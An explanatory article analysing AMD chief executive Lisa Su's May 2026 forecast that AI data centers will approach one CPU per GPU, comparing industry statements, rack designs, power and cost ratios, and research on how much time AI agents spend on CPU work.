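# Lisa Su's May 2026 forecast of one CPU per GPU in AI data centers

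## What Lisa Su said in May 2026, and what it means

On 5 May 2026 Lisa Su, chief executive of the American chip company AMD, told investors that she saw AI data centers moving closer to one CPU per GPU. AI systems had typically had one CPU for every four or eight GPUs. CPUs are general-purpose processors that run ordinary programs such as databases and operating systems, while GPUs do many calculations in parallel and run most AI models. Su attributed the shift to the spread of AI agents, systems in which a model works through a task in steps and calls other software between its outputs. AMD sells server CPUs under the name EPYC and data-center GPUs under the name Instinct. Its main rival in server CPUs is Intel.

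Su was speaking on AMD's quarterly earnings call, where management takes questions from stock analysts. AMD (2026) reported first-quarter revenue of $10.3 billion, up 38% from a year earlier, with data-center sales up 57% to $5.8 billion. In her opening remarks, Su doubled the company's forecast of the yearly server CPU market in 2030, from about $60 billion to more than $120 billion. AMD had set the lower figure six months earlier. Joshua Buchalter of TD Cowen, who asked the first question, said it had been a while since he last opened with CPUs. The analysts wanted to know what had changed since the earlier forecast.

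### Her answer to Vivek Arya

The ratio came up when Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked whether CPU growth for agents was extra business or came at the expense of GPUs. He also asked what share of AI spending server CPUs made up before and after the new forecast. In AMD's (2026) transcript, Su called the growth "largely additive" because customers still need all their GPUs to run the models, and the agents then create more work for CPUs. She didn't give a share and instead discussed the ratio of CPUs to GPUs. People in the industry write the CPUs first, so 1:8 means one CPU for eight GPUs.

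Su said CPUs will make up a growing share of each gigawatt of computing that customers install, though the ratio of CPUs to GPUs was "very hard to call exactly". In the past, the CPU had mostly served as a host for the GPUs, with one CPU for every four or eight GPUs, but the ratio was now "getting closer to a 1 to 1 configuration". With "lots and lots of agents", she said, one could even imagine more CPUs than GPUs.

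That last step requires reading "and" as "than" in the record of Su's remarks. AMD's transcript and 24/7 Wall St.'s *AMD CEO Lisa Su Says CPUs Will Match GPUs 1-to-1* (2026) both have "more CPUs and GPUs". Read literally, this would mean more of both, which makes little sense as the next step after 1:1. A post two days later by Dan McNamara, the head of AMD's server business, supports the correction. AMD's *Agentic AI Changes the CPU/GPU Equation* (2026) says that agents were moving the ratio toward 1:1 and in some cases higher on the CPU side.

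The 24/7 Wall St. headline is firmer than anything Su said. She described a trend but declined to say where it would stop. She also left out most of the details needed to check her forecast later.

Su gave no date for the one-to-one ratio. She spoke in the present tense, and although the market forecast on the same call ran to 2030, she did not tie the ratio to that year. She also did not say whether the ratio compares numbers of chips or amounts of power. She first mentioned a gigawatt, which is a measure of power, and two sentences later cited 1:4 and 1:8, which are ratios of chip counts. The natural reading is that she meant chips, because those older ratios describe how many GPUs share a CPU inside one server.

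It is also unclear whether she meant only new installations or all the machines that customers run. If an operator with 100,000 GPUs and 12,500 CPUs, a ratio of 1:8, adds 100,000 GPUs at 1:1, its whole fleet will have 112,500 CPUs for 200,000 GPUs, or about 1:1.8. Su's references to "installing" a gigawatt and to customers' "deployments" suggest that she meant new installations, for which the forecast would be easier to fulfil.

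### Why a GPU needs a CPU at all

Running an AI model mostly means multiplying large grids of numbers. This work splits into thousands of independent calculations, and GPUs have thousands of units that can work at the same time. *CPUs are Back* (Wong and Patel, 2026), a survey for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts CPUs at 100 to 1,000 times worse than GPUs for this work, in both speed and efficiency. CPUs are good at programs with many decisions, where each step depends on the result of the last and delays matter.

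GPUs still need a CPU in the same server to schedule the work, move data in and out and manage the system. Engineers call this CPU the head node, or host. The number of head-node CPUs depends on how the manufacturer designs the server and has little to do with what users ask of the model. McNamara says one head-node CPU served four to eight GPUs in the chatbot era, which matches Su's figures.

Newer designs have somewhat more CPUs per GPU. Wong and Patel described one CPU for every two or four GPUs as the usual pairing. Nvidia's coming generation pairs one Vera CPU with two Rubin GPUs, and AMD's own design pairs one Venice CPU with four MI455X GPUs. Amazon pairs one of its own CPUs with four of its own Trainium accelerators (the general term for AI chips, including GPUs). So Su's 1:8 ratio already described older machines, and part of the move away from it was not caused by agents.

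Agents add work outside the model. Inference means running a trained model to produce output, and with a plain chatbot it is nearly the whole job. The GPUs compute an answer to a question, and the application returns it. An agent breaks a goal into steps, many of which happen outside the model. It may query a database, run a program, check whether it has permission for an action, test the result and then return to the model for the next step. McNamara listed steps of this kind in his post, and this branching, stop-and-start work suits a CPU.

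But they don't have to run on the CPU next to the GPUs. McNamara spent much of the post warning customers not to simply put more CPUs into their GPU servers. He describes the extra CPUs as going into their own racks, which stand beside the GPU racks and connect to them over a fast network. A site with 8,000 GPUs would have 1,000 CPUs in head nodes at a ratio of 1:8, or 2,000 at 1:4. To reach one CPU per GPU, the operator would have to add another 7,000 or 6,000, nearly all in servers without GPUs, so the ratio inside the GPU servers would barely change.

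### Three kinds of demand

Su had sorted server CPUs along these lines earlier in the call, when Buchalter asked how the market forecast could double so fast. She divided demand into general-purpose computing, head nodes for accelerators, and CPUs for the work of agents. General-purpose computing is the work servers did before the AI boom and still do, such as running websites, company databases, and payroll. Later, Aaron Rakers of Wells Fargo asked about prices, and she used the same division to explain where the growth would come from. She said general-purpose demand was growing at a low double-digit rate. Head nodes were a smaller business but were also growing. Agent work made up the largest part of the increase.

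She gave no figure for the agent part. She told Buchalter that AMD had based its market forecast on customers' own long-term forecasts and an analysis of workloads, but she didn't detail either. As of that call, AMD's word was therefore the only support for the claim that agents account for most of the growth. AMD's finance chief, Jean Hu, made a stronger claim in June. According to Stocktwits' *AMD CFO Says Agentic AI Is Driving 'Tremendous' CPU Demand*, Hu expected racks for agents to become the majority of the $120 billion market, rather than just the largest part of its growth.

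Su told Ross Seymore of Deutsche Bank that each kind of work needs a different CPU design, and that AMD's advantage was its broad range of CPUs. Using different designs makes technical sense. A head node should be fast on each core (one of the many processing units inside a CPU) so that expensive GPUs do not sit idle, while a server for agents benefits more from having many cores because it runs many separate tasks. But the argument also suits AMD commercially, and Su made it when asked about competitors with CPUs based on designs from Arm, the British chip designer.

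On AMD's next results call, on 4 August (*Q2 2026 Advanced Micro Devices Inc Earnings Call*, 2026), Su named the same three groups, but this time she described agents as a source of growth across all of them, including general-purpose servers. This is plausible, since an agent that searches a company's database makes work for the ordinary server that holds the database. But it makes the ratio harder to determine, because it is no longer obvious which CPUs are needed because of AI.

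### Who had said it before

Su referred to a conversation already going on in the industry, which had appeared in print by 9 February 2026, when Wong and Patel published their survey. They traced the new demand for CPUs to agents and to reinforcement learning, a training method in which the model tries out actions and receives a score for each. When the task is to write code, a CPU has to compile and run that code before it can be scored. They reported that the leading AI laboratories were running short of CPUs for this purpose and competing with cloud companies for ordinary servers.

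Their main physical evidence was Microsoft's "Fairwater" site, which serves OpenAI. A 48-megawatt building for CPUs and storage there supports a 295-megawatt GPU cluster, a power ratio of roughly 1:6. They expected future GPUs to need a larger CPU share. This supports the direction of Su's forecast, toward more CPUs per GPU. The 1:6 ratio is not directly comparable to her 1:1, because it measures power while she seems to have compared numbers of chips, and the smaller building also houses storage.

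The 1:1 figure appeared in print two weeks later, ten weeks before Su's call. Burke (2026) wrote in *Can the CPU Market Meet Agentic AI Demand?*, a note for the analyst firm Futurum, that reinforcement learning and agents were pushing ratios in AI clusters "back toward 1:1". Burke gives no chip counts to support this and names no cluster where it had happened.

Intel discussed the ratio next, on its results call of 23 April. In the prepared remarks, published as Intel's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026), chief executive Lip-Bu Tan said only that the ratio was moving back towards the CPU. When questioned, he told Seymore that it used to be 1:8, was now 1:4 and could move towards "parity or even better", according to the transcript in Intel's *INTC Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). MarketBeat quoted the same phrases in its account of the call.

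Later, finance chief Dave Zinsner gave Buchalter different figures. He said training systems generally had seven or eight GPUs per CPU and inference systems probably had three or four, while with agents the ratio was "potentially even flipping the other direction a little bit". Fortune (2026) reported that Zinsner said the ratio could reach parity or flip, but in the transcript Tan is the one who says "parity". The ratios of 1:8 for training, 1:4 for inference and 1:1 for agents combine the two answers.

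Tan described a change over time, in which the whole industry has moved from 1:8 to 1:4 and keeps going, while Zinsner described kinds of work that exist side by side. In Zinsner's version, a company's ratio depends on what it uses its machines for, and one that mostly trains models could stay near 1:8 for years while agents spread everywhere else. AMD's two statements differ in the same way, since Su compared past and present and McNamara compared chatbots and agents. Zinsner's version seems more useful, though his figure for training fits poorly with Wong and Patel and with Burke, who counted reinforcement learning among the main reasons for the CPU shortage. Zinsner may have meant the older stage of training, in which a model learns from a fixed body of text and few programs need to run.

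TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, was more cautious than the chipmakers about the ratio. *The Great Rebalance*, an undated TrendForce article written after March 2026, forecast that systems for agents would go from between 1:4 and 1:8 to between 1:1 and 1:2. It also cited an estimate by Arm that a data center will need four times as many CPU cores per gigawatt once agents are common. Four times as many CPUs would turn 1:4 into 1:1 and 1:8 into 1:2, which matches TrendForce's range. The article does not present the range as a calculation, so the match may be a coincidence. If it isn't, the forecast depends heavily on one estimate from a company that had just begun to sell its own CPUs. Nvidia's pairing of one Vera CPU with two Rubin GPUs is already at the lower end of the range, 1:2, without any added servers for agents.

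Su's statement is therefore less original than the headlines suggested, and only a little better supported. AMD, Intel and Arm all profit if customers believe they need more CPUs. The research firms have less at stake, but their case for equal numbers of CPU and GPU chips relies on forecasts and reports of shortages. Shortages are good evidence that demand has exceeded supply, but they are little help in predicting whether the CPU-to-GPU ratio will settle at 1:3, 1:1 or higher.

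### If CPUs outnumber GPUs

Su gave no ratio for the last step of her answer, in which CPUs come to outnumber GPUs. If there were two CPUs for each GPU, that would be eight times as many CPUs per GPU as at her starting ratio of 1:4, and sixteen times as many as at her other starting ratio of 1:8. Most of the processors in such a data center would also be outside the GPU servers.

However, Su's condition, "lots and lots of agents", makes her claim more modest and closer to Zinsner's view that the ratio depends on the workload. A site where agents spend most of their time compiling code might well need two CPUs per GPU, while one that answers chatbot questions needs few CPUs beyond those in its head nodes. Su could be right about the first kind of site even if the industry average is well below one CPU per GPU.

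## What a CPU-to-GPU ratio counts

Su seems to have counted chips, as do most people who quote 1:4 or 1:8. But an operator can also compare processor cores, electric power or spending, for one server, one rack or a whole site. The resulting ratios differ a great deal. In a data center with as many CPUs as GPUs, the GPU racks may use seven times as much power as the CPU racks and cost more than ten times as much.

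### Where 1:4 and 1:8 come from

Both ratios describe the inside of a server. According to the software company Red Hat, servers usually had one or two CPUs for every eight GPUs when most AI machines did training. Each CPU chip sits in a socket on the server's main board, so an eight-GPU server has a ratio of 1:4 with two sockets filled and 1:8 with one. Wong and Patel say Google's servers for its own accelerator, the TPUv7, have two sockets.

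Some people who say 1:8 may be counting the two CPUs in the two-socket machine as one host. If so, part of the move from 1:8 to 1:4 that Intel's Tan described is only a change in counting. This is a guess, but it would explain why Su and McNamara both gave a range of four to eight GPUs per CPU for what was by then a fairly standard machine.

Newer systems fill a whole rack, a cabinet of servers that work as one machine. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 has 36 CPUs and 72 GPUs, according to Red Hat, a ratio of 1:2. AMD's competing rack, Helios, also has 72 GPUs, but AMD's brochure lists 18 CPUs, one on each tray of four GPUs, for a ratio of 1:4. Helios therefore has half as many CPUs per GPU as the NVL72, although AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, expects the industry to approach one CPU per GPU. An operator that chose Helios over the NVL72 would halve the ratio in its GPU racks, regardless of its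 agents' workload.

Counting cores changes the comparison again. ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios Architecture Deep Dive* describes the CPU on each Helios tray as a 96-core version of Venice, which comes to 24 cores per GPU. AMD says in a technical post that the rack's Venice chips have up to 256 cores each, or 64 per GPU. Nvidia's Vera has 88 cores and serves two GPUs, which comes to 44 per GPU. Nvidia's rack therefore has more cores per GPU than Helios with the 96-core chip and fewer than Helios with the 256-core chip, although it has twice as many CPUs in both cases.

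### Parity needs CPUs outside the GPU rack

Rene Haas, chief executive of Arm, told analysts much the same a day before McNamara's post about separate CPU racks. In StatementDog's transcript of Arm's results call, *ARM Holdings PLC (ARM) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, he calls the head-node ratio "a little bit fixed" because the GPU's design largely determines how a CPU feeds it. He expected the growth to come from racks that hold only CPUs. (StatementDog labels the speaker as Arm's finance chief, Jason Child, but GMT8 Press attributes remarks from the same answer to Haas.) Both companies want to sell CPUs for such racks, but the design of Helios supports their point about the head-node ratio, since each tray comes with one CPU and four GPUs and an operator can't easily change that.

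A Helios rack needs 54 more CPUs to reach one CPU per GPU, and an NVL72 needs 36. Haas mentioned an Nvidia rack with 256 Vera CPUs, which would be enough for seven NVL72 racks. Arm's own air-cooled rack holds 60 CPUs, two in each of its 30 servers, according to Mohamed Awad in *Announcing Arm AGI CPU*, Arm's post on the chip. (Despite its name, the AGI CPU is an ordinary server processor, with 136 cores.) An AMD customer would need roughly one such rack for each Helios. Racks are therefore a poor unit for measuring the ratio, because one CPU rack per GPU rack and one CPU rack per seven GPU racks can both mean one CPU per GPU.

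Pairing one Helios with one Arm rack is hypothetical, but it shows how much the measures differ. *Secret Agent CPU* (Bajarin, 2026), an analysis for the research firm Creative Strategies, estimated prices of about $300,000 for a CPU rack and more than $4 million for a GPU rack. These are general figures, not quotes for the two products.

| What one counts | Helios rack | Arm CPU rack | CPU side to GPU side |
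|---|---|---|---|
| Racks | 1 | 1 | 1:1 |
| Chips | 72 GPUs, 18 CPUs | 60 CPUs | 1.1:1 |
| CPU cores | 1,728 | 8,160 | 137 cores per GPU |
| Power | up to 245 kW | 36 kW | 1:7 |
| Cost | over $4 million | about $300,000 | 1:13 |

In the rows for power and cost, the 18 head-node CPUs count on the GPU side because they share the GPU rack's power supply and price. The power figure for Helios is the heat its cooling system must remove, according to ServeTheHome. That is close to the rack's power use, since nearly all the electricity a rack uses becomes heat. Bajarin also estimated the power difference at about seven to one. He expected agents to push the ratio of chips toward 1:1 but warned that this would not mean an equal split of power or capital spending. Even at $500,000, his most optimistic price for a CPU rack, the ratio of spending on CPU racks to spending on GPU racks would be 1:8.

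### Watts at Fairwater

A CPU needs far less power than a GPU, so a site with equal numbers of each would have a CPU-to-GPU power ratio well below 1:1. Arm's rack works out at 0.6 kW per CPU, including memory, networking and everything else in the rack. Helios works out at 3.4 kW per GPU, including a quarter of a head-node CPU. With this hardware, equal numbers of CPUs and GPUs would give a power ratio of about 1:6, which is what Wong and Patel found at Microsoft's Fairwater site.

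However, Fairwater probably has fewer CPUs than GPUs. Its 48-megawatt CPU building would run 80,000 CPUs at 0.6 kW each, but only if it held no storage, and Wong and Patel refer to "tens of thousands". Fairwater's GPUs also predate Rubin and probably use less power than those in Helios, so the same amount of power would run more of them.

The Next Platform's *Arm Comes Full Circle With Homegrown, AI-Tuned Server CPU* (2026) puts a one-gigawatt AI data center at 500,000 to 600,000 accelerators, or 1.7 to 2 kW for each. At that rate, Fairwater's 295-megawatt GPU cluster would have roughly 150,000 to 175,000 GPUs, and the CPU building would add at most about one CPU for every two GPUs. Head nodes would add perhaps another quarter or half a CPU per GPU, so the site might just reach one CPU per GPU. The storage must lower that ratio, but Wong and Patel don't say by how much.

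Wong and Patel expect the CPU share to grow because accelerators gain more work per watt with each generation than CPUs do, a reason that has little to do with chip counts. Suppose a new GPU produces twice as much code per watt for a CPU to test, while the new CPU can test only a third more per watt. The operator then needs 50% more CPU power for each watt of GPU power, even if the agents behave as before. Wong and Patel made this argument about reinforcement learning, where a delay in testing holds up the training run, but it should also apply to agents that write code for customers.

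### Arm's cores per gigawatt

Arm forecasts the number of CPU cores per gigawatt of data center power, not per GPU. Its *CEO Keynote*, the slides from its March 2026 chip launch, gives 30 million cores per gigawatt for AI today and 120 million once agents are common. Converting these figures to CPUs per GPU requires assumptions about how many cores a CPU has and how many GPUs a gigawatt supports.

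The Next Platform assumed about 100 cores per CPU for today's sites, which gives 300,000 CPUs for its 500,000 to 600,000 accelerators. That is one CPU for every 1.7 to 2 accelerators, already close to the NVL72's ratio. For the later figure, it assumed 120 cores per CPU in one place and wrote of "well north of 1 million CPUs" in another. If the number of accelerators stayed the same, 1 million CPUs would mean 1.7 to 2 CPUs per accelerator.

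Converted this way, Arm's 30 million cores imply a site that already has about one CPU for every two GPUs. The fourfold rise Arm forecasts would bring that to two CPUs per GPU, which is well past parity and also past TrendForce's range of 1:1 to 1:2. TrendForce's range fits a fourfold rise only from the older ratios.

The conversion has a serious flaw, because the extra CPUs need power as well. In Arm's own racks 120 million cores would draw about 530 megawatts, more than half of the gigawatt. Arm's slides compare its rack with one of x86 servers, the kind of CPU that Intel and AMD make, which fits 4,352 cores into the same 36 kW. With those, 120 million cores would use about 990 megawatts and leave almost nothing for GPUs. (The comparison is Arm's estimate, and Arm has every reason to make x86 look bad.)

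Burke (2026) raised this objection in *Arm's $15 Billion CPU Opportunity Hinges on Agentic Data Center Design*, two days after the launch. He calculated that CPUs would take most of the site's power and that there would be about seven CPU servers for every GPU server. He suspected the forecast might reflect the particular needs of Meta, which runs large recommendation systems and was Arm's first customer for the chip.

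The result is less extreme when counted in chips, but still odd. At 136 cores per CPU, the site would have about 880,000 CPUs. The remaining 470 megawatts would run 235,000 to 280,000 accelerators at The Next Platform's density, so the site would have more than three CPUs per accelerator.

In its slides, Arm asks whether four times as many cores can fit "in the same power envelope" and calls this a problem. Its proposed solution is a more efficient CPU. The Next Platform calculated 2.2 watts per core for Arm's AGI CPU and 3.9 for Intel's 128-core Xeon. These figures cover only the chip, and Arm's rack uses twice as much power per core once memory and other parts are included. Arm estimates that its racks need about half the power of x86 racks for the same number of cores, so an Arm system with four times as many cores as an x86 system would still use about twice the power.

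In Arm's forecast, CPU chips take more than half of a site's power but only a few percent of its budget. At an investor session after the launch, Haas put the cost of a one-gigawatt data center at roughly $50 billion, and another Arm executive put the price of a comparable x86 chip at just under $2,000, according to Arm's transcript. At that price, the 880,000 CPUs would cost about $1.8 billion, or 4% of the total, not counting the servers that house them.

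Haas has been fairly open that the multiplier is a rough estimate. In a June speech at Computex, a trade fair in Taipei, recorded as *【原音呈現LIVE】安謀執行長Rene Haas 發表主題演講* (2026), he said people kept asking him to show the math behind the fourfold increase. He called it "a hard number to predict" and said he did not know whether four, six or eight would prove right.

On the May call he had also doubted that CPU chips would outnumber GPUs, though he thought the balance of cores would shift toward the CPU. With 550,000 accelerators per gigawatt, his 120 million cores would fit on fewer CPUs than GPUs only if the average CPU had at least about 220 cores. Few CPUs have that many today, although AMD's largest Venice does. Su's forecast seems best read as a claim that demand for CPU cores will grow a lot.

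Arm also counts deployments in cores. In Arm's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Haas said Amazon planned to use tens of millions of Graviton5 cores for agents. Converting that figure to a CPU-to-GPU ratio requires knowing how many cores each Graviton5 has and how many accelerators those CPUs will serve.

### What parity costs at a site with one gigawatt

Many operators have trouble getting enough electricity, so a CPU rack may take the place of a GPU rack. How many GPUs an operator gives up for parity depends on three quantities. Let P be the power of the site, g the power per GPU with its head-node share, and c the power per CPU in a separate rack. If the operator adds x CPUs per GPU, the number of GPUs is

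P ÷ (g + x × c).

A site full of Helios racks has g = 3.4 kW and x = 0. One gigawatt then supports about 294,000 GPUs and 73,000 CPUs, or one CPU for every four GPUs. Parity requires another three-quarters of a CPU per GPU. At Arm's figure of 0.6 kW per CPU, this adds 0.45 kW per GPU, so the site can power about 260,000 of each, which is 34,000 (12%) fewer GPUs than before.

The loss is larger with other CPU racks. Nvidia's Vera rack uses 200 kW to run 256 CPUs. The x86 rack in Arm's comparison has 17 servers with 256 cores each, so it probably has 34 CPUs with 128 cores each.

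| CPU rack | Power per CPU | GPUs at parity | Loss against 1:4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm AGI CPU | 0.60 kW | 260,000 | 12% |
| Nvidia Vera | 0.78 kW | 251,000 | 15% |
| x86, by Arm's estimate | 1.06 kW | 238,000 | 19% |

These CPUs are not equally fast, so the work of the last one may take more or fewer of the others. The totals are somewhat too high because a real site also needs power for cooling plants, storage and the network between racks. If that overhead grows in proportion to the racks, the percentages stay the same.

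The GPU's power draw matters about as much as the CPU's. If each GPU draws 1.8 kW, the middle of The Next Platform's range, moving from a 1:4 ratio to parity reduces the number of GPUs by 20%, even with Arm's CPUs. That percentage falls as GPUs draw more power. Two CPUs per GPU, a ratio Su could only imagine, would reduce the Helios site to about 225,000 GPUs, nearly a quarter fewer than at 1:4.

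Whether moving power from GPUs to CPUs is worthwhile depends on how much time the GPUs would otherwise spend waiting for CPUs. Bajarin modeled a one-gigawatt site and found that giving 5% of the power to separate CPU racks raised useful output by about 2% and cut the cost of each token (a word or piece of a word) by about 3.7%. He put the break-even point at roughly 10% of the power, beyond which the lost output outweighed the savings. He also reported a 1.7% rise in capital cost, which appears to be a mistake for a 1.7% fall, because the other two figures are consistent only if the cost falls, and by his own prices a CPU rack is cheaper per kilowatt than a GPU rack.

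With Helios and Arm racks, 5% of the power would give a ratio of about 1:1.8, and 10% would give about 1:1.1. A 1:1 ratio would take 12%, slightly above Bajarin's break-even point. This comparison applies one firm's model to hardware the model did not include, so the exact gap means little. Still, it suggests that an operator short of power would have reason to stop between 1:2 and 1:1, unless its agents use CPUs more heavily than Bajarin assumed.

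### CPUs in another building

The CPUs that agents use don't all have to be on the same site as the GPUs, although the gigawatt calculation puts them there. The web and database servers that an agent queries may be in another country. Wong and Patel reported that Amazon and Microsoft were building large numbers of their own CPUs, and also buying x86 servers, to handle the extra internet traffic from agents. For reinforcement learning, however, they wrote that the CPUs should be close to the GPU cluster so that the GPUs don't sit idle.

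A company might have 100,000 GPUs and 25,000 head-node CPUs at one site, while its agents keep another 75,000 CPUs busy in an older data center. The GPU site's CPU-to-GPU ratio is 1:4 and may stay there for years, but the company as a whole has one CPU per GPU. Counting only the GPU site would miss the agents' effect on the ratio. The 75,000 CPUs may also not be new. Bajarin's market model includes a discount for existing cloud servers that take on agent work, and he expected the discount to shrink as operators install racks built for agents. Where old servers have spare capacity, the ratio can rise without AMD or any other company selling more chips.

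A count of all the server CPUs and GPUs sold in a year would include CPUs that run agents in other buildings, but also CPUs bought for websites and payroll. To tell them apart, an operator would have to record how much of each server's time goes to agents.

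## What CPUs do while an AI agent works, and how much of the time it takes

Researchers have measured this for single agents, mostly on test machines and mostly for agents that write code. Programs, searches and other tools outside the model took between a tenth and nearly nine tenths of the time, depending on the job. For coding agents, they usually take between a fifth and two fifths. CPUs are often partly or wholly idle during that time, because the agent is waiting for a website, a disk or a program that uses only one core.

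### A coding task from start to finish

In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, working on 144 bug-fixing tasks and timed most of the steps. They used the model Claude Haiku 4.5 for 33 tasks and GLM-4.7-Flash, which they ran on their own GPU, for the other 111. An average task took 5.8 minutes with Haiku and 10.8 minutes with GLM.

A CPU first receives the request and builds the prompt, the text that the model will read, from the developer's words, the agent's standing instructions and a list of available tools. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) also lists routing, document retrieval and policy checks as CPU tasks. A CPU then starts a sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agent's code will run. In the tests, each sandbox held the project and all the software it depends on, typically 3.5 GB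 of files.

Starting up took 31% to 48% of the total time and did not involve GPUs. Most of the delay came from a quirk of Podman, the container software, which had to change the ownership records of all those files. A commercial service could avoid much of this delay by keeping sandboxes ready. The paper's headline figure of 55% to 60% of the time spent outside the model is therefore probably too high for agents in general.

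Next the GPU takes over, and the sandbox sits idle. The GPU reads the whole prompt at once, then writes its answer one token at a time. The answer is usually a short plan with an instruction, such as to open a file or run the tests. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, studied 11.7 million model requests from agents at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. The median request had 70,026 input tokens and 188 output tokens.

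At this point, the CPU in the GPU server still has to split the text into tokens. *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (Adiletta, Ji and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement in which this took up to 49% of the wait for the first token, in a case where the GPU already had much of the prompt in memory. So the time researchers count as model time includes some CPU time.

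Then the agent program, which runs on a CPU, reads the model's instruction and starts the tool inside the sandbox. Reading or editing a file took less than half a second in the AgentCgroup tests, and shell commands took four to six seconds on average. Running the project's own tests accounted for 73% of the command time with Haiku and 45% with GLM. The model can't continue until it gets the result, so the GPU meanwhile has nothing to do for this task.

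The GPU is rarely idle, though, because a shared service gives it other users' requests in the meantime. Ant Group's GPUs ran at about 75% utilization during the day on weekdays, even though its agents typically paused for about a second between model calls.

Finally, a CPU collects the tool's output, adds it to the record of the task and sends the longer prompt to the model. The GPU normally keeps its earlier calculations on the prompt in memory and processes only the new part. If a tool runs too long, the service may discard those calculations to make room, and the GPU must then redo them. *SAGA* (2026) describes coding agents on a 32-GPU cluster that spent 38% of their time on this repeated work.

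The loop then starts again. In *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) counted an average of between 7 and 37 rounds per task in three sets of coding problems. Agents mostly read files in the early rounds and mostly run commands in the later ones. In at least 85% of the tasks that Zheng, Yang and colleagues recorded, the agent ran the same tests three or more times in a row.

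The number of rounds a job takes depends heavily on the model. Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, ran Claude Code with Google's Gemma model on data-analysis tasks. The agent needed 18 rounds on average with reasoning on and 109 with it off, mainly because without reasoning it kept retrying file edits that failed. A better model can reduce the CPU work for the same job, and a forecast based on today's agents would not account for that reduction.

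A chatbot usually answers a single question within seconds, without needing a sandbox or a second round. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured ten agent applications whose tasks took from seconds to several hours.

Su's forecast also depends on agents whose sandboxes run on servers. Choi and colleagues note that Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex command-line tool and GitHub Copilot's agent mode commonly call a model in a data center but run their commands on the user's machine. When a developer's laptop runs the tests, the agent adds GPU work to the data center but hardly any CPU work, which lowers the CPU-to-GPU ratio.

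### Training on thousands of runs

Model developers also run very large numbers of agents to train their models through reinforcement learning. For a coding model, the developer collects software problems that come with tests. The model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt runs in its own sandbox and goes through the same loop as a customer's task. A CPU then runs the tests, and the result becomes the attempt's score. GPUs use the scores to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the actions behind good scores become more likely. The next round starts with the adjusted model.

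The sandboxes need CPUs because GPUs can't run compilers and test suites. Intel's *The Rising CPU:GPU Ratio in AI Infrastructure* lists training in complex 3D simulations as another use that needs many CPUs. This need is less certain than the need to run code, because Intel sells CPUs and some simulators run on GPUs instead.

Delays can waste more GPU time in training than in everyday use. When a customer's agent waits for a slow test, the GPUs can serve somebody else. In training, they may have to wait until every attempt in the round has been scored, and attempts at the same problem can take very different amounts of time. Zheng, Yang and colleagues ran one task three times, and it took 222, 259 and 402 seconds. If those three attempts made up a training round, the last score would arrive three minutes after the first. Developers can let the GPUs start earlier, but then they must either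 drop the slow attempts or train on attempts by an older version of the model.

A hypothetical round of 1,000 problems with eight attempts each would need 8,000 sandboxes at once. Zheng, Yang and colleagues estimate that a machine with 128 GB of memory can hold 32 to 64 sandboxes if each gets its peak memory, so the round would take 125 to 250 such machines. Even with 64 sandboxes, the 24 cores of their test machine would be less than 36% busy on average, so the developer would be buying CPUs largely for the memory that comes with them.

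This calculation applies figures from agents working on benchmark problems to training, where sandboxes may behave differently. The best evidence for the size of the demand from reinforcement learning is still Wong and Patel's report that the leading laboratories were running short of CPUs.

### Time spent outside the model

*Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (Raj, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) examines where CPUs slow AI agents down. Three of the five authors work at Georgia Tech and two at Intel. The team ran five agents on two machines. One had a 64-core Intel Xeon CPU and an Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 GPU, and the other had a 72-core Nvidia Grace CPU and a faster GPU, the Nvidia H200. The agents used small models, with at most 32 billion parameters.

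| Agent's job | Main tool | Share of total time, Xeon and RTX Pro 6000 | Share of total time, Grace and H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions from a 115 GB document collection | Document search | 81–83% | up to 89% |
| Answer questions from the web | Page summarizer | 48% and 55% | 40–45% |
| Write code | Running the code | 25% and 38% | up to 65% |
| Chemistry, heavy molecules | Generating 3D shapes | 85% | 88% |
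| Chemistry, medium molecules | Generating 3D shapes | at most 42% | at most 47% |
| Solve math problems | Online calculator | at most 12% | at most 23% |

(Where the table has "at most", Raj and colleagues gave the model's share, and the figure is what remains.)

The chemistry agent calculates the possible shapes of a molecule. This calculation took nearly all the time for heavy molecules, but the AI model took more than half the time for medium ones. Only the molecules changed, so the CPU has no typical share of the time even for a single agent on a single machine.

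Some of the high figures are partly due to how the tests were set up. The tests used LexRank, an older program that runs on the CPU, to summarize web pages. A language model would have moved that work to the GPU. LexRank is a reasonable choice because it invents less, but an operator with spare GPU time might use a language model. The document search used an exact method, while many commercial systems use a faster approximate one. The tests also used small models, which answer quickly, so the other steps took up a larger share of the time.

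The coding results are more useful for judging Su's forecast, because the CPU share went up when the GPU got faster. Suppose a task takes 100 seconds, 38 running code and 62 running the model. A GPU three times as fast cuts the model time to about 21 seconds, so running code takes 65% of the new total. The GPU can then serve three times as many tasks, so Wong and Patel's argument about power also applies to chips, unless CPUs speed up as much or developers use the faster GPUs for larger models.

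CPU work took more than half of the time in an Intel coding experiment described in *Agentic AI Demands More Than GPUs* (Nenni, 2026). A GPU wrote solutions to more than 2,000 programming tasks, and a many-core CPU system ran and checked them, which took slightly longer than writing them. Nenni uses this result to support a recommended number of CPU cores per GPU. The article, which appeared on SemiWiki under an Intel banner, does not give the times or name the model. Intel also tells its customers that slow CPU servers often become the main bottleneck when an agent has to compile and test code.

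Nenni also describes an agent that looked for anomalies in financial filings. Its web searches for extra information took much longer than the model did, and Nenni counts them as CPU work. But the time in a web search is mostly spent waiting for somebody else's server. In the tests by Choi and colleagues, web-search agents spent 49% of their time waiting for such services, while their own CPUs did little work.

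Yuan and colleagues, whose paper also has an Intel author, found that tools took a smaller share of the time. They ran Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen on two Nvidia H100 GPUs and gave Claude Code five sets of tasks. On GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, tools took up to 28.7% of the time, again because of web searches and page downloads.

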